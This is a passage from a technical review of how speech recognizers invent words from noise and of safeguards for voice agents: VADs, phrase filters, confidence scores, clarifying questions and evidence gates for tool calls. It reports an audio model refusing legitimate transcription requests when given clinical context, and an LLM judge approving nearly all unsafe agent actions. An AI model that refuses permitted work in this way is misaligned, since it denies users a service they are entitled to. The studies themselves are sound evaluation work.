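| Rank 64, with spoken phrases | 47.8% | 82.7% | 4.1% | 39.8% |
| Rank 128, without spoken phrases | 7.1% | 29.2% | 11.3% | 83.9% |
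| Rank 128, with spoken phrases | 24.1% | 81.6% | 4.7% | 46.4% |

Zolkepli presents the rank-64 model with spoken phrases as the best. It reduced the share of room-tone clips transcribed with invented words from 61.9% to 2.4%. That is a drop from 26 clips to one in a set of only 42, so the model's true rate could be as high as about 12%.

The same model still wrote words on 47.8% of the voice-free recordings. The rate on ordinary noise may be lower, because Zolkepli collected these recordings from large-v3's failures. Zolkepli used Silero to confirm that they contained no speech, so a developer who ran Silero first would have blocked them all.

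The rank-64 pair is also one of the two pairs in which adding the spoken phrases increased the number of inventions. The version without them invented text much less often, but it lost about half of the real phrases, and the English error rate of 4.1% is just above the 4.0% limit Zolkepli sets for models anyone would use in practice. Within that limit, the model that invented text least often is the rank-16 one with spoken phrases, which still wrote words on 61.1% of the voice-free recordings.

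All of the trained models did worse than unmodified large-v3 across the 58 languages. The English results of some of them hardly changed, so a developer who tested those models only in English wouldn't notice the decline.

The study is a preprint by a single author at Scicom, a Malaysian company, and one of the speech synthesizers is Scicom's own. The same synthesizers produced the training and test phrases, so some of the gain in recovery may come from familiarity with those voices. Zolkepli has released the data, so other researchers can check the results with human speakers.

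In *Calm-Whisper*, Wang and colleagues removed over 80% of Whisper's inventions by training only attention heads. Zolkepli, however, found that training only the attention parts barely reduced inventions, and that the model also needed changes to its feed-forward layers, which process each token separately. Wang and colleagues used different noise and trained for longer, so it would be worth running both methods on the same test, which nobody has done.

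### Deleting known phrases

As a last check, the recognizer's software can search the finished transcript for phrases that Whisper often invents. Barański and colleagues first remove loops and then delete every phrase on their list. A phrase is listed only if it appeared more than four times in their tests on noise and a separate model of English rates it as improbable. The second condition keeps ordinary expressions such as "thank you" off the list, but "thanks for watching" is on it.

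The list misses 11 of the 15 phrases that Whisper invented most often, because they are too ordinary to qualify. These 11, which include "thank you", "okay" and "bye", account for 39% of everything it invented. They are also the words most likely to confirm a payment or end a call.

A developer could add "thank you" to the list anyway. A user who thanks the assistant would then get no reply, which would do little harm. But if the assistant asks "Shall I email you the receipt?" and the user answers "Thank you", the answer disappears and the assistant keeps waiting. Adding "okay" would block the invented confirmation of the plumber's payment, but anyone who really said "okay" would have to confirm in another way.

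A user may actually say even a rare phrase on the filter's list. If a user says, "Tell Maria thank you for watching the kids," the filter deletes "thank you for watching", and the language model receives "Tell Maria the kids." The list also includes "I'm not sure what I'm doing here", which some users will really say.

Barański and colleagues suggest adding a check that compares the sounds of a suspicious phrase with the audio. The filter would delete the phrase only if the match was poor or the sounds had implausible lengths. A clearly spoken "thank you" should pass, but the check takes extra computing time.

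Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala got much weaker results from their own version of the filter. It reduced invented text on everyday sounds from 44.3% to 38.8%, and on city sounds only from 76.1% to 75.4%. But their list had just 11 phrases, compared with 294 in the original, and it omitted "so", which Wang and colleagues found to be by far the most common output on the same city sounds.

Longer lists create more false alarms. Zolkepli found that about 18% to 22% of Whisper's transcripts of clips with speech exactly matched an entry in the collection of 40,891 phrases. Some of those transcripts may also have been invented, but a filter that used the whole collection would probably delete many real messages. It is safer to apply a long list only when a VAD has found no speech.

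### Audio language models as recognizers

Audio language models can invent speech even though they have access to the sound. In one example from *HalluAudio* (2026), researchers asked eleven models what the speaker says in a recording with no intelligible speech. MiMo-Audio reported "Thank you for watching!", and Phi-4-Multimodal reported "and subscribe for more videos!" GPT-4o-Audio-Preview produced a sentence about rising tuition costs. Only Step-Audio-2-Mini correctly described white noise.

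This is a single recording, and the question implied that somebody was speaking. Gemini 2.5 Flash also invented a sentence for this recording, but both it and Qwen3-Omni-Flash correctly found no speech in the two silent clips in *MECAT*. The wording of the question may explain the difference.

Some developers use such models only as recognizers, instructing them to write down what the user says. These models can fail in ways that Whisper normally doesn't, because they have also learned to follow instructions. In *Likelihood-Constrained Acoustic Reranking for Training-Free Hallucination Mitigation in LLM-Based ASR*, Kuang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) studied four recognizers built on language models. When a speaker said "please translate", a model sometimes translated the sentence instead of transcribing it. Models also turned mixed Chinese and English speech into one language, got stuck in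 loops, or dropped most of what the speaker had said.

The researchers propose that, for each token, the recognizer consider only candidates at least 55% as probable as the most likely one, then choose the one that best fits the audio. If "station" has a probability of 0.5 and "gare" has 0.3, the recognizer chooses whichever fits the audio better. When the researchers removed the probability limit and chose tokens by audio fit alone, the word error rate rose by more than 600 percentage points. The recognizer evidently needs its knowledge of language, even though that knowledge also causes errors.

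With the limit in place, the method removed between 39% and 57% of the failures that an automatic detector had found. But only 29% of the repaired outputs were faithful to the speech. Another 52% contained ordinary recognition errors, and the rest still had a serious failure that the detector had missed. The researchers built their test from cases in which the models had already failed, so it doesn't show how often such failures happen. They also didn't test silence.

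A model can also refuse to transcribe. In *When Audio-Language Models Fail to Leverage Multimodal Context for Dysarthric Speech Recognition*, Moure, Pokel and colleagues (2026) tested whether information about a speaker's diagnosis and symptoms would help ten audio language models transcribe people with dysarthria, a condition that makes speech slurred or weak. Across 11,218 recordings, the information mostly made no difference or made the transcripts worse.

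Google's Gemma-4-12B refused 2.4% of the recordings of real speech when given a plain instruction to transcribe. When the prompt included clinical information, it refused about 24%, including 52% of short commands to a digital assistant, although the task was still only to transcribe. It responded to the speaker's words as if they were a request to it, with replies such as "I cannot fulfill this request".

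The problem may not be specific to medical information. In two other models, unrelated text of the same length did almost as much damage as the clinical details, while extra instructions about transcription did much less. Developers often give assistants long prompts about a company and its products, and these prompts could have a similar effect. Further training on recordings with clinical prompts removed the damage in both models the researchers retrained.

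A VAD can still protect an audio language model from noise, because it works before the model receives the sound. A phrase filter is harder to use, since an assistant that answers audio directly may never produce a transcript of the user's words.

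## Checking the transcript before acting on it

Some invented text will get past any filter. Whether the assistant acts on it depends on what the language model receives besides the words and what the software requires before it executes a tool call.

### What the software can pass on

A developer can add a note to the user's message to explain, for example, that the text came from a speech recognizer, that the no-speech probability was 0.9, and that a VAD found only 0.2 seconds of speech in a three-second clip. A language model that received "Okay." with this note would have evidence that the transcript may be wrong.

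| Extra information | What it could reveal | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Word confidence | Which words the recognizer was unsure of | Fluent inventions can score high |
| No-speech probability | The clip may contain no speech | Some serving software doesn't return it |
| Alternative transcripts | Other things the speaker may have said | "Nothing" is rarely among them |
| Timestamps and VAD output | Words written where nobody was speaking | A cough can count as speech |
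| Tags for noise or missing speech | Why a word is doubtful | The tags need extra detectors |

Researchers have tested word confidence, alternative transcripts and tags, mostly on misheard words. It is unclear how well a language model would use the no-speech probability.

### Confidence scores as error detectors

A confidence score is a number between 0 and 1 that estimates how likely a word is to be right. In *Evaluating ASR Confidence Scores for Automated Error Detection in User-Assisted Correction Interfaces*, Kuhn, Kersken and Zimmermann (2025) tested whether such scores can be used to find mistakes. They ran nine recognizers on 90 three-minute English recordings and flagged every word that scored below a threshold.

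Precision, the share of flagged words that were actually wrong, ranged from 0.41 for Google to 0.55 for Deepgram. Recall, the share of wrong words that were flagged, ranged from 0.36 for AssemblyAI to 0.64 for Rev AI. Whisper had a precision of 0.48 and a recall of 0.54, so about half of its flags were false alarms and nearly half of its errors went unflagged.

A developer would probably get worse results, because the researchers chose the best threshold for each transcript by comparing the transcript with the correct text, which a working assistant doesn't have. They also left out 7,489 missing words, because a word that isn't in the transcript has no score.

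The scores were better at identifying bad transcripts than bad words. For all nine recognizers, transcripts with a lower average score contained more errors. That could help someone decide which long recordings to check, but a voice assistant often has to judge a single word.

Kuhn and colleagues counted all wrong words together, so their results don't show how well the scores detect invented words. In one discouraging case, a Deepgram model gave a score of 0.86 to a phantom "Yeah" that a Vapi customer reported. The best threshold for Deepgram in the study averaged 0.81, so a filter with that threshold would have kept the word.

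The researchers also had 36 people correct Whisper's German transcripts while listening to the audio. The participants removed 47% of the errors without underlining and 48% when the software underlined the words it scored as most doubtful, so the underlining made no detectable difference.

### Asking about the doubtful words

An assistant can ask the user about words it isn't sure of, but the right question depends on what went wrong. If a passing lorry drowned out a word, the assistant should ask the user to repeat it. If a name isn't in the recognizer's vocabulary, repeating it probably won't help, but spelling it might.

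*Proactive for Uncertainty* (Peng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that tries to make this distinction. Four small detectors use the internal state of NVIDIA's Parakeet recognizer. One marks words that noise has probably garbled, another marks clear but unfamiliar words, a third marks places where the recognizer seems to have missed something, and the fourth labels the type of distortion. GPT-5.2 receives the transcript with these tags and can question the user for up to three rounds.

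On clear recordings of financial calls, the detector for unfamiliar words caught 57.96% of the wrong words. An ordinary confidence measure caught 23.66% at the same false alarm rate, about 4% of correct words. Most words are correct, so even a 4% rate produces many false alarms. In a transcript of 1,000 words with 50 errors, the detector would flag about 29 of the errors and 38 correct words.

The questions reduced the word error rate in all the tests, most of all on noisy speech.

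| Recordings | Before | After three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Financial calls with noise | 17.57% | 12.12% |
| English with an Indian accent | 6.08% | 4.72% |
| Newspaper text read aloud | 4.23% | 3.77% |

GPT-5.2 also played the user, so no real users took part. It had access to what the user had meant to say, and a synthesizer spoke its answers in a clear voice. When the synthesizer imitated the original speakers' accents instead, the error rate on Indian-accented English fell only to 5.15%, so the improvement was about a third smaller.

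The detector that labels distortions was poor at recognizing noise and echo but fairly good at recognizing missing audio, where its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.79 out of 1. Because it labels each word, it might also flag words that a recognizer produced during silence. However, the researchers tested it only on recordings of speech, and Parakeet may behave differently from Whisper.

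In *Ask, Don't Guess*, Parashar, Jyothi and Sarawagi (2026) describe a system that interrupts while the user is still talking. They transcribed the same conversations from a distant microphone and from one close to the speaker, then trained a model to predict where the two transcripts would differ. This trains the model to find errors that a clearer repetition could fix. Its inputs include a voice activity detector's output around each word, because a word with little detected speech around it may have come from noise.

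The system asks about a stretch of words if the expected benefit is large enough:

$$\sum_k (m_k - c_R) \ge c_I$$

Here $m_k$ is the expected number of errors that repeating word $k$ would fix, $c_R$ is the penalty for repeating a word, and $c_I$ is the penalty for an interruption. Suppose $c_R$ is 0.4 and $c_I$ is 1. Three doubtful words with expected errors of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 total 1.2 after subtracting $c_R$ for each word. This exceeds $c_I$, so the system asks the user to repeat them. A single invented "Okay." counts as at most one error, so its total is at most 0.6. The system wouldn't ask about it even if the word were certain to be wrong, because the rule counts errors without considering their consequences.

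On recordings of meetings, the questions removed 23% of word errors when a synthesizer spoke the replies and 16% when the replies came from the close microphone. Both results required a burden of about 6 per minute, counting each interruption as 1 and each repeated word as 0.05. The system asked for at most six words at a time, so it interrupted roughly every 10 to 13 seconds, which few users would tolerate.

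Parashar and colleagues also gave Gemini 3.8 Flash the recognizer's five best versions of each sentence and asked for a corrected one. This removed about 6% of the errors in the meetings without interruptions. Always picking the most accurate of the five would have removed 28%, so the list often contained a better version that the language model couldn't identify.

If a whole short message is doubtful, the system asks the speaker to confirm it, as in "Did you say 'okay'?" If the reply is empty, the software deletes the doubtful words. This would correctly remove invented text, as long as the recognizer doesn't also invent words for the silent reply.

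These replies were simulated too, so neither study shows how people react when an assistant asks them to repeat something they never said. Some would probably guess at what the assistant was asking for. An open question such as "What would you like me to do?" is safer than one that suggests the invented words.

### Repairing the transcript with a language model

Asking a language model to correct the transcript avoids interrupting the user, but a model without access to the audio can only replace unlikely text with more likely text. It has no obvious mistake to correct in a fluent invented phrase such as "Thank you for watching!", and it may make a clumsy one more convincing, for example by changing an invented "Okay, sand it" to "Okay, send it".

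The corrector can also add invented words. Fang, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Hallucinations, More Verification*, simply told DeepSeek-V2 to correct transcripts of Mandarin speech and output only the corrected text. The character error rate, which works like the word error rate but counts characters, rose from 5.06% to 53.10%.

Most of the increase came from text the model added. In one English example from the study, a language model received "where is the nist hotel" and replied that it couldn't answer the question. In another, the transcript broke off after "by saying", and the model made up a quotation to finish the sentence.

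The researchers then added safeguards one at a time. The model first had to decide whether the sentence contained an error. If so, it had to locate the error, consider how the word sounded and choose among similar-sounding candidates. It could try again if it wasn't confident, and a final check discarded corrections that didn't follow the steps.

| Correction method | Added characters | Total error rate |
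|---|---|---|
| None | 0.12% | 5.06% |
| Plain instruction | 38.76% | 53.10% |
| With a check for errors first | 2.10% | 8.19% |
| With correction in steps | 0.68% | 7.05% |
| With repeated attempts | 0.27% | 4.89% |
| With a final check | 0.20% | 4.69% |

Even the full method left more added characters than the original transcripts had. It produced fewer errors in total only because it fixed enough wrong characters to make up for the added ones. It fully corrected 383 sentences but introduced errors into 98 that had been right, about one for every four it corrected.

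DeepSeek-V2 is an old model, and a current one would probably follow the plain instruction much better, but it still couldn't check its corrections against the audio. Developers who use a corrector should therefore keep the original transcript so that someone can later see which words the corrector added.

Confidence scores can make a corrector more cautious. In *Confidence-Guided Error Correction for Disordered Speech Recognition* (Hernandez, Arias-Vergara and colleagues, 2025), the language model received a confidence score after each word. For example, it should correct "how [1.00] many [0.85] rafelles [0.61]" to "how many refills". The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on 130,000 transcripts of people with Parkinson's disease, paired with what the speakers had said. They also tested it on TORGO, a separate set of recordings of people with dysarthria.

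| Recordings | Uncorrected | Corrected without scores | Corrected with scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| TORGO | 10.83% | 20.01% | 10.58% |
| Parkinson's, spontaneous speech and individual commands | 9.94% | 10.56% | 9.48% |
| Parkinson's, shared sentences | 15.64% | 4.69% | 4.95% |

On TORGO, the scores mainly stopped the model from changing words that were already right. The small improvement over the uncorrected transcripts depended on how the scores were calculated. Hernandez and colleagues tried twelve methods, and five left more errors than no correction at all. The large gain on the shared sentences probably came partly from training, since many participants had read the same material.

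The scores could lead the corrector to keep invented text, such as "Thank you for watching!", if every word in it has a high score.

### When a question is worth asking

The right response to a doubtful message depends on how likely it is to be invented and on how much harm acting on it would do. The following numbers are illustrative.

Suppose an assistant records 1,000 segments of audio, of which 950 contain speech and 50 don't. The recognizer writes words for all the segments with speech and for 60% of those without, which produces 30 invented messages:

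$$\frac{30}{950 + 30} \approx 3.1\%$$

Now the developer adds a VAD that removes 90% of the segments without speech and 1% of those with speech. The recognizer receives 5 segments without speech and writes words for 3 of them:

$$\frac{3}{940.5 + 3} \approx 0.32\%$$

Let $p$ be the probability that a message is invented and $C$ the cost of acting on an invented one. If a question costs 1 and settles the matter, the assistant should ask when

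$$pC > 1$$

If a wrong payment causes a loss of 500, the expected loss is 0.0032 × 500 = 1.6, so the assistant should ask. If playing the wrong song causes a loss of 5, the expected loss is 0.016, so it should play the song. Asking and acting break even when the loss from an error is about 315.

The words and their scores can change the estimate. The calculation is easiest with odds, the number of invented messages divided by the number of spoken ones:

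$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{P(\text{evidence} \mid \text{invented})}{P(\text{evidence} \mid \text{spoken})}$$

Suppose 40% of invented messages have a low confidence score, compared with 10% of spoken ones. If a message has a low score, the odds that it was invented rise fourfold, from 3 in 940.5 to about 12 in 940.5. Suppose also that 1% of users' spoken messages are just "Thank you". That phrase made up 24.8% of the inventions that Barański and colleagues collected, so it raises the odds about 25-fold.

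| Message | Chance it is invented | Expected loss, payment | Expected loss, song |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any message | 0.32% | 1.6 | 0.02 |
| High confidence score | 0.21% | 1.1 | 0.01 |
| Low confidence score | 1.3% | 6.3 | 0.06 |
| "Thank you" | 7.3% | 37 | 0.37 |
| "Thank you" with a low score | 24% | 120 | 1.2 |

In the last row, the assistant should ask even before playing a song. In that row, the phrase and the score count as independent evidence, which is doubtful because Whisper often writes stock phrases with high confidence. A high score here lowers the expected loss from a payment only slightly, so the assistant should still ask.

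"Okay" gives a less comfortable result. It made up only 0.9% of the inventions, and users often say it. If it is a tenth of the spoken answers to "Shall I send it?", the chance that a given "Okay" is invented falls to about 0.03%. The expected loss is then 0.14, so the assistant should send the money without asking again.

But people often hesitate before they approve a payment. If invented messages are ten times as common at that point as in the rest of the conversation, the expected loss rises to 1.4 and the answer changes. Developers should measure how often users stay silent after a payment question instead of relying on an average for all conversations.

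### Too many questions, and invented answers

At a rate of 0.32%, an assistant that confirmed every request would ask about 315 questions for each invented request it caught. Users asked that often will probably start saying "yes" without listening, and the assistant will then also catch fewer misheard amounts and names.

Participants in the study by Kuhn and colleagues reacted similarly to warnings. They were clearly more likely to change underlined words than other words when the software underlined about 4% of the text, but the difference was too small to detect when it underlined 13% to 21%. Seven of the 16 people who commented on the feature said they had begun to ignore it.

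Parashar and colleagues warn that a system like theirs may interrupt people more often if the recognizer handles their accent or way of speaking badly. When an action is easy to reverse, the assistant can announce what it is doing and let the user stop it, instead of asking first.

A transcript can also contain an invented "yes", as in the example of the payment to the plumber. If an invented request leads the assistant to ask, "Shall I cancel the booking?", the user may be too confused to reply, and a noise could be transcribed as the answer. At the rates in the plumber example, asking still stops nearly all invented requests if the language model accepts only a clear "yes" or "okay". If it also accepts "thank you", about one noise in ten counts as consent.

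A second yes-or-no question would add less protection than the first. The hum that produced "Okay." once may well produce it again.

It is safer to require an answer that a recognizer would rarely invent, such as "Send two hundred pounds". The developer shouldn't include that phrase in the recognizer's starting text, since Whisper might then transcribe silence as that phrase. Someone with aphasia may find a full phrase much harder to say than "yes", so the assistant should also accept a tap on the phone's screen.

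### Demanding evidence for each action

A tap helps because it doesn't depend on the transcript. *Hallucination as Exploit* (Zhang, Zheng and Yang, 2026) turns this idea into a general rule for agents that work with screenshots, documents and web pages. Such an agent might misread an invoice and pay the wrong account.

The researchers call this *hallucination-to-action conversion*. It happens when an unsupported claim takes the place of a condition that an action requires, or hides that the condition isn't met, and so changes what the agent does. The language model may have made up the claim or adopted it from something it read. A false claim that doesn't affect the action doesn't count.

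Their defence separates proposing an action from authorizing it:

1. The language model proposes a tool call.
2. The software looks up the preconditions for that type of call. An email, for example, needs a trusted recipient, content that the user intended and permitted attachments.
3. Separate programs examine the original material, such as the code of a web page or the text in an image. They issue a record for each precondition that they can confirm.
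4. A simple program, the gate, allows the call only if every precondition has an acceptable record. If evidence is missing but the action is reversible, the agent asks the user. If the evidence contradicts the action or a required source isn't trustworthy, the gate blocks it.

The gate does not accept any text from the language model as evidence, even a confident statement that the user approved a payment. It checks only for a record from another program.

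The researchers prove a limit on how often an unsupported claim can still get an action approved:

$$P(\text{wrongly allowed}) \le \delta_{\text{schema}} + \delta_{\text{impl}} + \sum_{p \in U} \epsilon_p$$

The first term is the chance that the list omits an important precondition, and the second is the chance that a software fault lets the action bypass the gate. $U$ is the set of listed preconditions that lack support, and $\epsilon_p$ is the chance that a program wrongly confirms precondition $p$. If the first two terms are 0.1% each and two unsupported preconditions each have a 0.5% chance of false confirmation, the limit is 1.2%.

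The limit is useful only if all the terms are small. When GPT-5.4 drafted the lists for 12 new tools, it found only 46% of the 50 preconditions that experts had identified. A repair process that ended with an expert's approval raised this to 100%.

In an audit of 500 tasks, Zhang and colleagues identified 1,103 unsupported claims that mattered to an action.

| Agent | Claims that led to unsafe execution | Share |
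|---|---|---|
| No defence | 1,103 | 100% |
| Safety instructions in the prompt | 547 | 49.6% |
| Evidence gate | 0 | 0% |

The 100% is unsurprising, because the undefended agent had nothing to stop a proposed action. The zero also results partly from the design, since the gate rejects any action without the required records. The 49.6% is more informative, because it shows that telling a model to be careful stopped only about half of the unsafe actions.

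A separate test gives a better idea of how the gate might work in practice, because programs had to extract the evidence from the content itself. None of the 140 unsafe actions got through, though with so few cases the true failure rate could be as high as 2.67%. In another test, in a web browser, the agent completed only 85.7% of the legitimate tasks.

Using a second language model as a judge worked badly. GPT-5.4 approved 99% of the unsafe actions in one test, and the best of several improved versions still approved 79%.

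### What would count as evidence in audio

Zhang and colleagues tested the gate on screens and documents, not on speech. They also treat the user's instruction as trustworthy. In a cascaded voice assistant, that instruction is the transcript, so their gate would accept an invented "Okay." as proof that the user agreed.

A gate for speech would need to treat "the user said this" as a claim that requires evidence. For a payment, the preconditions might look like this:

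| Precondition | Possible evidence | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody spoke | A VAD run on the original audio | It mistakes a creak for speech |
| The words match the sound | A different type of recognizer produces the same words | Both mishear the same word |
| The speaker is the customer | A comparison with the customer's recorded voice | The customer has a cold |
| The answer came after the question | Timestamps | The assistant's own voice echoes back |
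| The customer approves this amount | A tap on the screen, or a phrase that names the amount | A telephone line has no screen |

The second recognizer shouldn't be another version of Whisper, because audio that makes one version invent words usually does the same to the others. A probe on the recognizer's internal state could add evidence that somebody spoke, if it works on clips it wasn't trained on.

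Requiring several checks to agree helps most when they fail for different reasons. Suppose a voice activity detector wrongly accepts 10% of noises as speech, and a second recognizer writes the same invented word as the first for 5% of all noises. If the errors are independent, both checks fail on only 0.5% of noises. If the same noises cause both errors, the figure could be as high as 5%. Both programs analyse sound from the same microphone, so their errors probably overlap. Asking the user to confirm by tapping a screen avoids this problem because background noise can't produce a tap.
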